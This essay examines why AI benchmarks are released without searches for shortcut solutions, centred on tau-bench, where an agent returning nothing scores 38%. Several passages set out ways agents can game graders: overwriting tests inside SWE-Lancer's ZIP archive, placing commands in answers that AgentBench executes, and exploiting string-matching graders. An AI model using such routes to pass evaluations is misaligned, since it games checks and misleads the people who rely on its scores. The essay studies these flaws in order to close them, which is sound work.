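# Why academic AI benchmarks are published without a search for shortcut solutions

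## How a benchmark is built, graded and published

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a grading procedure that researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of tasks a system passes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, needed a way to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. It chose concrete problems with public training data and measured performance on data the systems had not seen. Benchmarks have since become the field's main way of settling arguments. Researchers accept a new method largely because it beats the best earlier score, and AI companies present new models with a table of benchmark results.

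All of this assumes that a system that scores well has the ability the benchmark's makers meant to test. Between 2024 and 2026, several audits found shortcuts in well-known benchmarks, meaning ways to pass some or all of a benchmark without that ability. Outsiders usually do these audits, which check a benchmark's tasks and grading after it has been built. Without knowing how a benchmark is made, it is hard to judge why its makers didn't find the shortcuts before publishing it.

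### Tasks, graders and harnesses

Each task gives the system something to do, and a grader checks whether the system did it. The grader can be a program, a suite of software tests, a text match or another AI model. The harness is the software that runs a system on every task and collects the grader's results.

In a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the grader compares the model's letter with the one in the answer key. Little can go wrong beyond a mistake in the key, and the test has a known baseline for no ability, since guessing among four options earns 25%.

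An agentic benchmark tests an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools over many steps. The agent works in an environment such as a website, a code repository or a company's database, and its result may be a changed environment, a piece of code or a paragraph of text. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) name two difficulties in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The makers have to build and maintain a working environment, and the grader has to judge an outcome with no fixed form. Simple arithmetic can't give the score that an agent with no ability would get, so somebody has to measure it by running a trivial agent, a program that does nothing, guesses or lists every answer.

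The harness also affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran the same models through the four agent programs that come with τ-bench. Changing the program moved a model's average score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to change the order of the models. Other organisations also write their own harnesses. The UK AI Security Institute maintains an implementation of τ-bench's successor. For one part of the benchmark, it also uses a grading model to judge whether the agent met goals written in plain language.

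### From idea to influence

τ-bench (the letter stands for "tool-agent-user") is a good benchmark to follow from beginning to end, because its makers described their work in detail and outsiders have since examined it closely. It comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, started from a gap. Earlier benchmarks gave an agent all its information at the outset, whereas a real service agent has to draw the facts out of a customer and obey company rules while doing it.

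τ-bench tests agents in two invented businesses, a shop and an airline. For each business, the researchers wrote a simplified database structure, a set of tools for reading and changing the data, and a policy document. GPT-4 wrote the code that filled the databases. The shop has 115 tasks and the airline has 50. Each task has an instruction for a second language model, which plays the customer, and a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. It was hard to make sure that each instruction led to only one correct result, so the researchers ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on a draft, read the transcript, reworded the instruction and tried again until they saw no ambiguity left.

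The grader multiplies two yes-or-no checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the database at the end of the conversation is identical to the one the listed changes would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the text the task requires, such as a refund amount. The agent passes only if both are 1. The grader is fast and repeatable because no human has to read anything, and the conversation can take any course.

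The τ-bench paper reports results for twelve models, each run at least three times per task. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, passing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. The paper presents the large remaining gap as a strength, since a benchmark that systems already pass has little left to measure. Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024, and the paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

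τ-bench quickly became influential. Its code repository carried a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score. Anthropic announced in late 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best results on the benchmark, and announced the same of Claude 3.7 the following year. In a post recounting both announcements, Sierra also looks forward to "a competitive leaderboard race among AI labs". Other researchers copied the design for medicine. The work also continued to earn academic recognition. Barres, who co-wrote the successor τ²-bench, lists three papers from the τ-bench family at the 2026 ICML conference, one of them as a spotlight.

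### When a pass is a correct pass

A score means what readers think it means only if two conditions hold, and Zhu and colleagues gave them the names now in use, task validity and outcome validity. Task validity holds when a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity holds when the grader passes a system if and only if the system solved the task.

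A grader can pass an unsolved task (a false pass) or fail a correct solution (a false fail). WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, includes a task to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The right answer was 63 minutes, but the judging model accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes plus 8 minutes. False fails can occur in BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, which has a question about the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie for smallest, one sensible query returns all of them and another returns only one, so a grader that compares results with those of a single stored query can reject a reasonable answer.

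*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how often the grader for τ²-bench gives a false pass or a false fail. Two annotators labelled 120 conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. When their labels were weighted to represent the full set of 2,160 conversations, the estimated rates on task correctness were 7.0% for false passes and 11.2% for false fails. These figures deserve some caution because one annotator was Im and the other was a colleague. They also describe ordinary agents that were trying to help the customer. A grader that rarely errs on such agents can still be easy to exploit with a program that does not try to do the task.

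### The agent that does nothing

In 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Typically, the customer wants to cancel a flight for a refund, and the agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. A correct refusal changes nothing in the database, so the list of expected changes is empty. These tasks also require no particular text in the reply.

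An agent that returns an empty message and stops passes all 19 tasks. It leaves the database unchanged, which is the expected result, so r_action is 1. The tasks require no text in the output, so r_output is also 1. The agent fails the other 31 tasks and scores 38%, higher than GPT-4o's 35.2% and the score of every other model in the original paper. Zhu and colleagues, who found the flaw while auditing ten benchmarks, also tested an agent that outputs all the data it can reach, which scored 40%.

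The comparison gets worse on the measure that τ-bench introduced. Its makers wanted to reward reliability, so they also report pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task on all of k attempts. An agent that does nothing is perfectly reliable. The leaderboard in the *τ-bench* repository shows what happens to the others:

| Agent (airline tasks) | Passes on one attempt | Passes on all of four attempts |
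|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 20.0% |

The problem continued with models released after 2024. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many models through a common harness, reports scores of 30% for GPT-5 and 16% for GPT-4.1 on the same 50 tasks.

Which condition fails here depends on what counts as solving the task. τ-bench defines success as the right final database plus any required text. By that definition, the silent agent succeeded without knowing any airline rules, so task validity fails. Zhu and colleagues describe the case this way in their main text. A stricter reader would say that a customer who gets no answer has not been served, in which case the grader issued 19 false passes and outcome validity fails. The detailed scoring sheet in the same paper follows this stricter reading,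 with τ-bench losing points for its grader and getting full marks for task design. I see these as two places to make the repair rather than a deep disagreement. The makers could require the agent to state why it refuses, or have the grader check that a refusal took place.

The unchanged-database check is useful for detecting agents that give in to the customer. Im's annotators confirmed 11 cases in which an agent made a change that the policy forbade. τ²-bench's grader failed all 11, while a small judging model that read the full transcripts passed 10. However, the check can't distinguish an agent that refuses a request from one that says nothing, because neither changes the database.

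Replacing the agent with a one-line function that always returns an empty reply would have revealed this. The harness handles everything else, and the agent's side of the run costs nothing, compared with about $0.38 per shop task for GPT-4o. The published results also contained a hint. The paper describes the airline domain as harder, yet Mixtral 8x22B, a fairly weak model, passed 31.6% of the airline tasks and only 17.7% of the shop tasks. A model that often fails to act would produce that pattern, but the paper does not break the airline scores down by task, so this explanation remains a guess.

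### Searching for shortcuts, and three checks that resemble it

Adversarial validation is a search for shortcuts, in which people or programs try to pass a benchmark without solving its tasks. The simplest form is running a trivial agent. Benchmark papers often describe other kinds of quality control, which readers can easily mistake for a search for shortcuts.

Checking whether the stored answers in an answer key are right is hard. For BIRD, two annotators worked independently and an expert reviewed the result, yet *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) still found many errors in a subset of the benchmark. But even a correct key does not protect the 19 airline tasks, because the right answer is to change nothing and the silent agent changes nothing.

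Running a reference solution shows that a correct solution passes, which guards against impossible tasks and graders that fail correct work. τ-bench has a reference solution for every task. In the 19 forbidden-request tasks, though, the reference solution makes no changes to the database. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state, so it passes for the same reason the reference solution does.

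A contamination check looks for benchmark items that leaked into a model's training data. It cannot detect a shortcut such as a program that returns an empty string, because that program has no training data.

Yao and colleagues did more checking than many. They ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on every shop task and re-examined each task with zero or low success. They were looking for tasks that were too hard to pass, and they don't describe a similar check for tasks that were too easy. They also knew that the grader was imperfect. They wrote that a pass might be "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful conversation, and gave the example of an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm.

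### Has anyone corrected it?

Some of τ-bench's faults have since been corrected. Princeton researchers maintain a cleaned set, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. They dropped the rest because of wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy, vague instructions and requests about dates already past. Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. Future AGI, a software company, counts more than 75 task fixes in the later release, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits many of them to an Amazon audit and to contributions from Anthropic. The announcement lists wrong expected actions, ambiguities and tighter evaluation criteria, but does not mention the agent that does nothing.

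*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the grading code before and after the March 2026 release. Airline grading still uses the same two factors, so a silent agent should still pass any airline task that expects no change and no particular text, although the release may have changed how many such tasks there are. A judging model now helps grade the shop tasks, but only 40 of them give it anything to check. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark that borrows 50 airline cases, keeps the grading formula "byte-for-byte identical" so that its scores remain comparable with the original.

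The flaw distorts comparisons between the best models less than it did, because models have improved and the best now routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in these domains, according to Sierra. But for the first year after τ-bench was released, while companies quoted its scores and researchers built on its design, readers had no way of knowing that an agent that did nothing would score 38%.

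The benchmark's developers had a working harness, a budget for twelve models and time to run single tasks 40 times, but they did not report a run with an empty agent. The developers of eight of the other nine benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed did not report results for any trivial agent either. There are three possible explanations. The first is that academic rewards discourage the search, since researchers earn publications and citations for a new and difficult benchmark and gain little by finding its faults. The second is that designers have no established procedure for deciding which shortcuts to look for, and even the empty agent is obvious only once somebody has thought of it. The third is that it may be sensible to release a benchmark early and repair it later, because a flawed benchmark is useful at once and its many users will find the faults more easily than its developers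 could.

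## The case that academic rewards discourage the search

A researcher who publishes a benchmark benefits if it is new, comes out before its rivals and attracts many users. Searching it for shortcuts helps with none of these and takes time that could go into more tasks or an earlier release. If the search finds shortcuts, the researcher has to repair tasks, rerun models and perhaps drop part of the benchmark. Finding none only adds a sentence to the paper that few readers will notice. Honest and competent researchers can therefore produce flawed benchmarks because they spend their time on the work that is rewarded.

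### From undervalued data to valued benchmarks

Complaints about these rewards are older than most agentic benchmarks. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) surveyed criticism of machine-learning datasets and described a research culture that prizes rapid progress, with ever larger models getting ever higher scores. They cite a 2018 paper by Sculley and colleagues on the incentives that make researchers chase benchmark scores, often at the expense of rigour. Sculley's group wanted the field to reward detailed evaluations, including negative results. Paullada and colleagues also concede that careful datasets would take more time, money and effort, and would therefore be smaller than today's most celebrated benchmarks. If only one team took this advice, its benchmark would be visibly smaller, and few readers could tell that it had been made more carefully.

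The most detailed testimony comes from applied AI. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for uses such as cancer diagnosis and landslide detection. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on countries in East and West Africa. Participants said that papers about models brought citations and made people competitive for jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and brought little reward. The paper's title quotes one of them, who worked on healthcare in India. Of the participants, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", the researchers' term for data problems that compound and do damage later in a project, and 45.3% had experienced two or more.

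These numbers are weaker evidence about benchmarks than their frequent citation suggests. Only nine participants worked in academia, and all 53 were building systems for practical use. The category closest to the incentive argument, "conflicting reward systems", covers 32.1% of participants, but its listed causes and warning signs include partners' weak grasp of data and damaged relations with those partners. This seems to describe friction in field projects more than academic publishing. Still, the interviews show that people across the field believe careful data work goes unrewarded.

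*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) repeats the judgement that the field undervalues data work, citing ten earlier works for it. It also describes attempts to change this, including a track for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Benchmark papers have since become common. *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024), which now covers work up to November 2026, lists 358 peer-reviewed benchmarks from the past three years that test models on images, video, sound or 3D scenes. Researchers therefore seem to get credit for releasing benchmarks, so the incentive argument has to be that little of this credit depends on whether they searched for shortcut solutions first.

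Outsiders, meanwhile, get credit for finding shortcuts in a published benchmark. Paullada and colleagues describe a line of papers in which researchers trained models on incomplete questions, such as reading-comprehension items with essential parts missing. The models did well even though a person could only have guessed the answers, which exposed the shortcut. An outsider who runs this test on a well-known dataset gets a publication, whereas running it before release would have delayed the dataset's creators.

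### Why the unmeasured task loses

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave this kind of argument its standard form in 1991. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In a simple version, the worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one. Pay rises by b for each unit of t₁, and the cost of effort, C, depends on the total. The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

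b × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one takes no extra effort and adds b to the worker's pay, so the worker moves every hour, however small b is. A familiar example is teachers who are paid by test scores and neglect whatever the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the employer needs both tasks done, a fixed salary can work better than a bonus, because a worker without a bonus has no reason to refuse the unmeasured task.

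For a benchmark's authors, the measured task is everything that shows in the paper and its reception: the number of tasks, the table of model scores, the release date, and the citations. The unmeasured task is the search for shortcuts. Researchers also care about being right, so they get some reward for t₂. In the simple version of the model, that reward makes no difference until it exceeds b. In more realistic versions, where the two kinds of work don't replace each other hour for hour, researchers do some searching, but less as the reward for visible work grows.

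The model fits academia imperfectly. No single employer sets b, and reviewers, hiring committees and readers each reward what they happen to notice. A search for shortcuts is also easier to observe than a teacher's patience, because authors can report a trivial agent's score in one row of a table. So whether the search goes unmeasured depends partly on whether reviewers ask for that row.

### A worked example

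The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a thorough search takes the authors 150 hours and has a 60% chance of finding a shortcut. If the shortcut stays in, there is a 10% chance that somebody exposes it later, at a cost to the authors, in reputation and repairs, worth 400 hours of their time. The search then saves them, on average,

0.6 × 0.1 × 400 = 24 hours

They would be spending 150 hours to save 24. Now suppose that 50 other teams use the benchmark and that each loses 20 hours to misleading results if the shortcut stays in. The search saves these teams, on average,

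0.6 × 50 × 20 = 600 hours

The search is well worth the effort for the field as a whole, but not for the researchers who would have to do it. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) ask researchers to weigh the cost of better benchmarks against the time and computing power that poor ones waste across the field.

The result depends mostly on the assumptions that exposure is unlikely and that other people bear most of the damage. With the other numbers fixed, the authors would break even only if the chance of exposure rose from 10% to 62.5%, or if exposure took 2,500 hours of their time instead of 400. The number of users also matters. With 12 teams instead of 50, the search would save users 144 hours, slightly less than it takes, and it would no longer be obvious that anyone should do it.

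Authors are worse off than the example suggests, because it leaves out the time needed to repair a shortcut. Leaving a known shortcut in place loses them 40 hours on average (10% of 400). If a repair would take longer than that, authors who would feel bound to repair any shortcut they found are better off not searching, even if the search takes no time.

### How one benchmark becomes the default

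Speed matters because a benchmark that catches on early is hard to displace. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, explains why, using the example of software that detects faked video. Researchers who test a new detector on a well-known benchmark get a familiar metric and rival detectors to compare against, while those who test on new data have to justify every choice to reviewers. Authors and reviewers therefore both have good reason to stay with the old benchmark, and Raza finds that they do. Of 13 widely cited deepfake benchmarks, 10 test for manipulated video of public figures, and 276 of 389 papers on detection methods (71%) address that threat. Raza argues that most of the actual harm comes from voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images of private people.

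If Raza is right, a benchmark's quality is only loosely related to how long people use it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) had earlier urged researchers to study the social and political pressures that make some benchmarks canonical. A team that spent a month searching for shortcuts while a rival was close behind could lose its benchmark's place as the default, and later repairs would not win it back.

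A popular benchmark can bring its creators a large reward in citations. Li and colleagues counted citations on 18 November 2026 and found that the top 10% of their benchmarks, 36 of the 358, had received 47% of all citations, or about 700 each, against an average of 88 for the rest. Research papers in general follow a similar pattern, with a few cited heavily and most cited much less.

*The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports that the top 18–20% of papers at ten computer science conferences receive nearly half of the citations. Attention to multimodal benchmarks looks more uneven, though part of the difference arises because the survey mixes benchmarks from early 2024 with others only months old.

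Li and colleagues also found that benchmarks with live environments, streaming deadlines or step-by-step scoring received a median of 6.0 citations a month, compared with 3.0 for static ones. The gap may partly reflect the popularity of agents, but the designs that attract the most citations are still the ones whose graders are hardest to get right.

Some fields never settle on a default benchmark. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers on models for satellite and map data and found 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of evaluations. Publishing a benchmark first brings less reward in such a field, so the pressure to skip the search for shortcuts should be weaker.

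Rankings also change how companies behave. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They analysed about two million contests between 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of 27 will tend to overstate how good the model is.

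Companies could also train their models on data from the contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this.

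The study is strong evidence that companies exploit a ranking once it matters, but weaker evidence about the people who build benchmarks. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Arena's problems may have grown gradually, through concessions to large companies. An organiser who needs those companies to take part has a reason to make concessions, but making them is a different failing from not looking for shortcuts before release.

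### Which flaws should survive

If the incentive argument is right, we should expect authors to search harder for flaws that raise scores than for flaws that lower them, because low scores at release make a benchmark more appealing. The τ-bench paper presented its low scores as a strength. Bowman and Dahl report that the organisers of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, had to exclude most of the datasets submitted in response to their 2019 call because BERT, a language model of the time, already did as well on them as human crowdworkers.

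The table lists inferences from the incentive argument about three kinds of flaw. None of the works above tests these inferences.

| Flaw | Effect on scores at release | Authors' reason to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| False passes by current models | Raises them | Strong, since removing them makes the benchmark look harder |
| False fails | Lowers them | Weak, since removing them makes the benchmark look easier |
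| Shortcuts that no current model takes | None | Weak, since removing them takes time and changes no result |

Later audits should therefore find relatively few false passes by the models in the original paper, but relatively many false fails and unused shortcuts. The unused shortcuts matter because a later model may use them.

Some current practice fits this argument. In Li and colleagues' survey, 17.9% of benchmarks used models to screen their questions. The MMStar and MMMU-Pro teams, who built two tests of image understanding, ran models without the images and removed questions the models still answered correctly. This filtering is a search for shortcuts, and it also lowers scores.

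τ-bench fits only half of the prediction. An agent that does nothing is a shortcut that no serious competitor was taking on purpose, and it survived. But the authors' hunt for shop tasks that were too hard could only raise the scores, so here they worked against the incentive.

False fails can also accumulate unintentionally. Some authors keep only the questions that current models get wrong, and Li and colleagues warn that this raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key, and that a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. Keeping only its failures leaves 190 sound questions and, if the model never matches a wrong key, all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Expert review can then remove the faulty questions, but finding many false fails in an audit doesn't by itself show whether the authors preferred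 low scores or filtered badly. Bowman and Dahl had already argued that questions current models fail are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

### How good is the evidence for motive?

The main objection to the incentive argument is that its evidence is mostly testimony and correlation. Sambasivan and colleagues recorded what practitioners said about their working lives. Paullada and colleagues and Longjohn and colleagues reviewed other people's complaints. The citation counts show that there is a reward, but not that anyone skipped a search to get it. None of these researchers asked benchmark authors why they had not run a trivial agent, or compared similar teams under different rewards. Readers can't tell from a paper whether its author decided against the check or never thought of it.

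Defenders can reply with evidence of what researchers do, as well as what they say. SuperGLUE would not release a system's main results until its developers had also run a test for gender bias. Bowman and Dahl report that a large majority of papers with SuperGLUE results still left out the bias score. Developers had already run the test, so the effort of running it can't explain the omission. These papers were about models, not benchmarks, but they show how readily researchers leave out a number that might embarrass them when nobody requires it.

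Hill and Stein measured the reward for speed in structural biology, in a study of more than 1,600 races between teams working on the same problem, described in Kellogg Insight (2025). The team that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years but was only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* presents a formal model in which scientists who gain by being first run smaller and weaker studies, and more competition makes this worse. Larger rewards for negative results also lowered quality in the model, so rewarding such results, as Sculley's group proposed, may not be enough to fix benchmarks.

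This reply makes it plausible that rewards affect how fast researchers work and what they report, but it does not show that researchers would have found the shortcuts under different rewards. τ-bench also fits the argument poorly because it came from a company, Sierra. Sierra gains from a widely used benchmark much as a university group does, but the term "academic rewards" is too narrow to cover its motives.

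Whether academic rewards discourage a search depends mostly on how long the search takes. In the worked example, a 150-hour search leaves the authors worse off, but an equally effective search that took less than 24 hours would leave them better off. A two-hour check would be worth running even with only a 5% chance of finding a shortcut, provided the shortcut was easy to fix. Running an empty agent on τ-bench needed only a one-line function and no payment for the agent's model. Rewards can explain why a team would skip a month of determined attacks on its own benchmark much better than they can explain why it would skip an afternoon's work that would have protected its members.

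## The case that designers lack methods for finding shortcuts

A simpler explanation is that designers didn't think to spend an afternoon looking for shortcuts. The designer of a task starts with an ability, imagines how a capable system would use it, and writes a grader that recognises the result. The designer then usually checks the task by running the reference solution and seeing that it passes. This produces an intended-path bias, in which the designer examines only the expected route. Other routes are also hard to list because they depend on the wording of the task, the grader's code, the files an agent can reach and the quirks of the test software. Even many failed attempts to find a shortcut don't prove that none exists.

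CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, had a fault of this kind. In one attack, a hacker who can't see a database's answers tells it to pause if a guess is right, then measures the delay. The command for pausing is SLEEP, so the grader searched the database's log for that word. But a query can contain the word without making the database pause, and the grader counted those queries as successful attacks too. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

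Designers can also foresee a risk but miss a specific way it could occur. The paper for SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, discusses the risk of agents tampering with the grader. The benchmark stores its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive so that an agent can't read them. However, an agent can list the archive's file names and overwrite the files without the password, so it can replace the tests with one that always passes.

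In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) charitably attribute poor benchmarks to developers' "limited knowledge of what constitutes a good benchmark", though they assume this rather than demonstrate it. If they are right, careful teams should miss shortcuts about as often as careless ones, and benchmarks should improve once better methods become known.

### Hiding half of the question

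Most of the older methods come from research on language datasets. The best-known concerns natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). For two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

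In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Since it never saw a premise, it could not judge whether one sentence followed from another, and it should have done no better than always giving the most common answer.

| Test set | Most common answer every time | Hypothesis only |
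|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The crowd workers had revealed the correct labels by writing their sentences in the same few ways. To contradict a premise, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "no". To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a cause, and for entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one. Some of this probably came from the instructions. SNLI's instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset.

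Gururangan and colleagues then split SNLI's test set into easy items, which the classifier had got right, and hard items, which it had got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. This suggests that the models relied on the same clues as the classifier, although plainly worded items may also be easier for a system that does compare the sentences.

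Poliak and colleagues ran similar tests on ten datasets in the same year. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that their hypothesis-only model did better on six of them than always guessing the most common answer. Two groups had already shown in 2017 that models could do very well on a story-completion test by reading only the endings.

Researchers call such a test a partial-input baseline. A high score reveals a shortcut, but a low score doesn't rule one out, because the classifier may be too weak or the clue may involve the withheld half of the input. In SNLI, for example, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailment items, compared with 0.2% of other items. A program could exploit this by comparing the words in the two sentences without understanding either one, but a hypothesis-only classifier couldn't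 detect it.

Finding the clues also doesn't remove them. *HypoNLI* (2020) tries two remedies, removing some of the training data and training models to resist the bias, but both change the model rather than the test.

### Filtering questions and writing them against a model

With adversarial filtering, designers search for shortcuts while they build the dataset. Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 with SWAG, a multiple-choice test of which sentence plausibly comes next. A program wrote many wrong endings for each question, and the researchers trained classifiers to tell these from the right ending by style. They replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers detected, and repeated this until the classifiers did little better than chance.

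A filter removes only the clues that its own classifiers can find. The language model BERT roughly matched human scores on SWAG within months of the benchmark's release, and Zellers's group built a successor, HellaSwag, with a stronger filter.

Filtering can also create new clues, as Gururangan and colleagues warned. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain the word "no", and 80 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments. A classifier that labels them all contradictions gets 80 right. If the designers delete those 80 as too easy, none of the remaining 20 is a contradiction, so a classifier can now use "no" to rule that answer out. Keeping 10 of each kind would make the word useless as a clue, which is why Gururangan and colleagues preferred balancing a dataset to deleting its easy items.

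A third method tests each question on a model as soon as someone writes it. Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, does this with a current model. Writers succeed when the model answers wrongly and other people confirm that the writer's answer is right. A question with telltale words fails if the model has learned to use them. But the questions target one model's weaknesses, which the next model may not share, and somebody has to keep recruiting writers. Bowman and Dahl's objection to collecting whatever current models get wrong also applies.

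None of these methods would have exposed SWE-Lancer's ZIP archive, because they look for clues in questions and answers, while agents can also attack the grader and the files around it. But designers can apply the idea behind the partial-input baseline to agents by removing something the ability requires and measuring how much of the score remains. If a classifier scores well without seeing the premise, or a customer-service agent scores well while returning nothing, the score doesn't come from the ability being tested.

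### What three checklists require

Researchers have since written checklists for people who build benchmarks. BetterBench has 46 criteria, which Reuel and colleagues drew from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 people, including benchmark developers. Two of them bear on shortcuts:

- **Report the score of random guessing.** This would expose a test on which a respectable score needs no ability.
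- **Validate the automatic grader.** This could expose a judging model that accepts wrong answers, as WebArena's did.

None of the 46 criteria requires developers to try to cheat. Even the random baseline might have missed τ-bench's flaw, because an agent acting at random could have changed bookings and failed tasks that a silent agent passed. Reuel and colleagues discuss resistance to gaming but leave it unscored, as they do other considerations that depend on context or are hard to verify. One scored criterion is that developers publish rules of use, which can include a request not to game the benchmark.

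Zhu and colleagues aimed their Agentic Benchmark Checklist at the outcomes and environments that agents work with. It has 43 items, of which 10 concern the tasks, 20 the grader and 13 the reporting. Three examples:

- **Isolate the agent from the correct answers and tests.** This would catch SWE-Lancer's overwritable archive.
- **Test programs on inputs that affect the output.** KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, includes functions such as relu(x − 2), which equals x − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If every test input is below 2, the right output is always 0, and a program that returns 0 without calculating anything passes.
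- **Report the score of a trivial agent.** This would catch the silent agent in τ-bench.

Only the last of the 43 items requires developers to run something that isn't trying to solve the tasks. Several others describe a property the grader should have, such as denying credit to an agent that lists every possible answer, but give no method for checking it.

The Agent-Eval Checklist comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, who reviewed known cases of agents gaming benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight patterns. Its 30 items read more like rules from computer security:

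- **Run an agent that gives empty responses on every task.** Any score above zero signals a flaw, so τ-bench's airline tasks would fail the check.
- **Never execute an agent's text as code.** The grader for part of AgentBench did this with some answers, so an answer could contain commands that rewrote the grader.
- **Count crashed tasks as part of the total.** An agent that solves 30 of 100 tasks and crashes on 60 deserves 30%, but it gets 75% if the harness leaves out the crashes.

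Five of the 30 items call for adversarial work. Developers have to run the empty agent, feed the text-matching code answers that should not match, add hostile cases to the grader's own tests, review the grader's code as an attacker would, and attack the whole process from setup to scoring.

| Checklist | Items | Call for an attempt to pass without solving | Need only documentation or shared files |
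|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench (2024) | 46 | 0 | about 33 |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025) | 43 | 1 | about 8 |
| Agent-Eval Checklist (2026) | 30 | 5 | 0 |

The last column involves some judgement. It includes items that developers can satisfy by writing a description, naming a licence or publishing their code, and excludes items that need an experiment or a change to the benchmark. The shift from describing a benchmark to attacking it is clear however borderline items are classified.

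Two limits of the checklists support the view that designers lack methods. The hardest item, attacking the whole process, is a single line in the Agent-Eval Checklist, with no procedure for doing it. Wang and colleagues also point out that someone has to work through every question again for each new benchmark and each revision, so they built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to do the audit.

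Checklists also mostly record flaws that somebody has already found. Zhu and colleagues list the origin of each item in theirs, and the item on trivial agents comes from what was learned from τ-bench, so Yao and colleagues could not have followed it when they built τ-bench in 2024.

### Did designers really lack the methods?

The best evidence for this view is that capable people miss shortcuts even when they have no reason to avoid finding them. Samuel Bowman led the creation of SNLI and helped expose a shortcut in it three years later. Since he was willing to publish a flaw in his own dataset, he is unlikely to have avoided looking for one earlier.

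CVE-Bench is another example, because Zhu was also the lead author of the paper that introduced it. When the team applied their own checklist to it, they found the SLEEP fault and a second one. One task was to make a website contact a forbidden server, but an agent could pass by contacting the server directly. Closing this route cut success rates by 10%. The same people had missed both faults before they had a method, so this is about as close to a controlled comparison as the evidence gets.

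CVE-Bench is still a single case, and the team's incentives changed along with their method. By then they were writing a paper about rigorous benchmarks, so every flaw they found in CVE-Bench helped show that their checklist worked.

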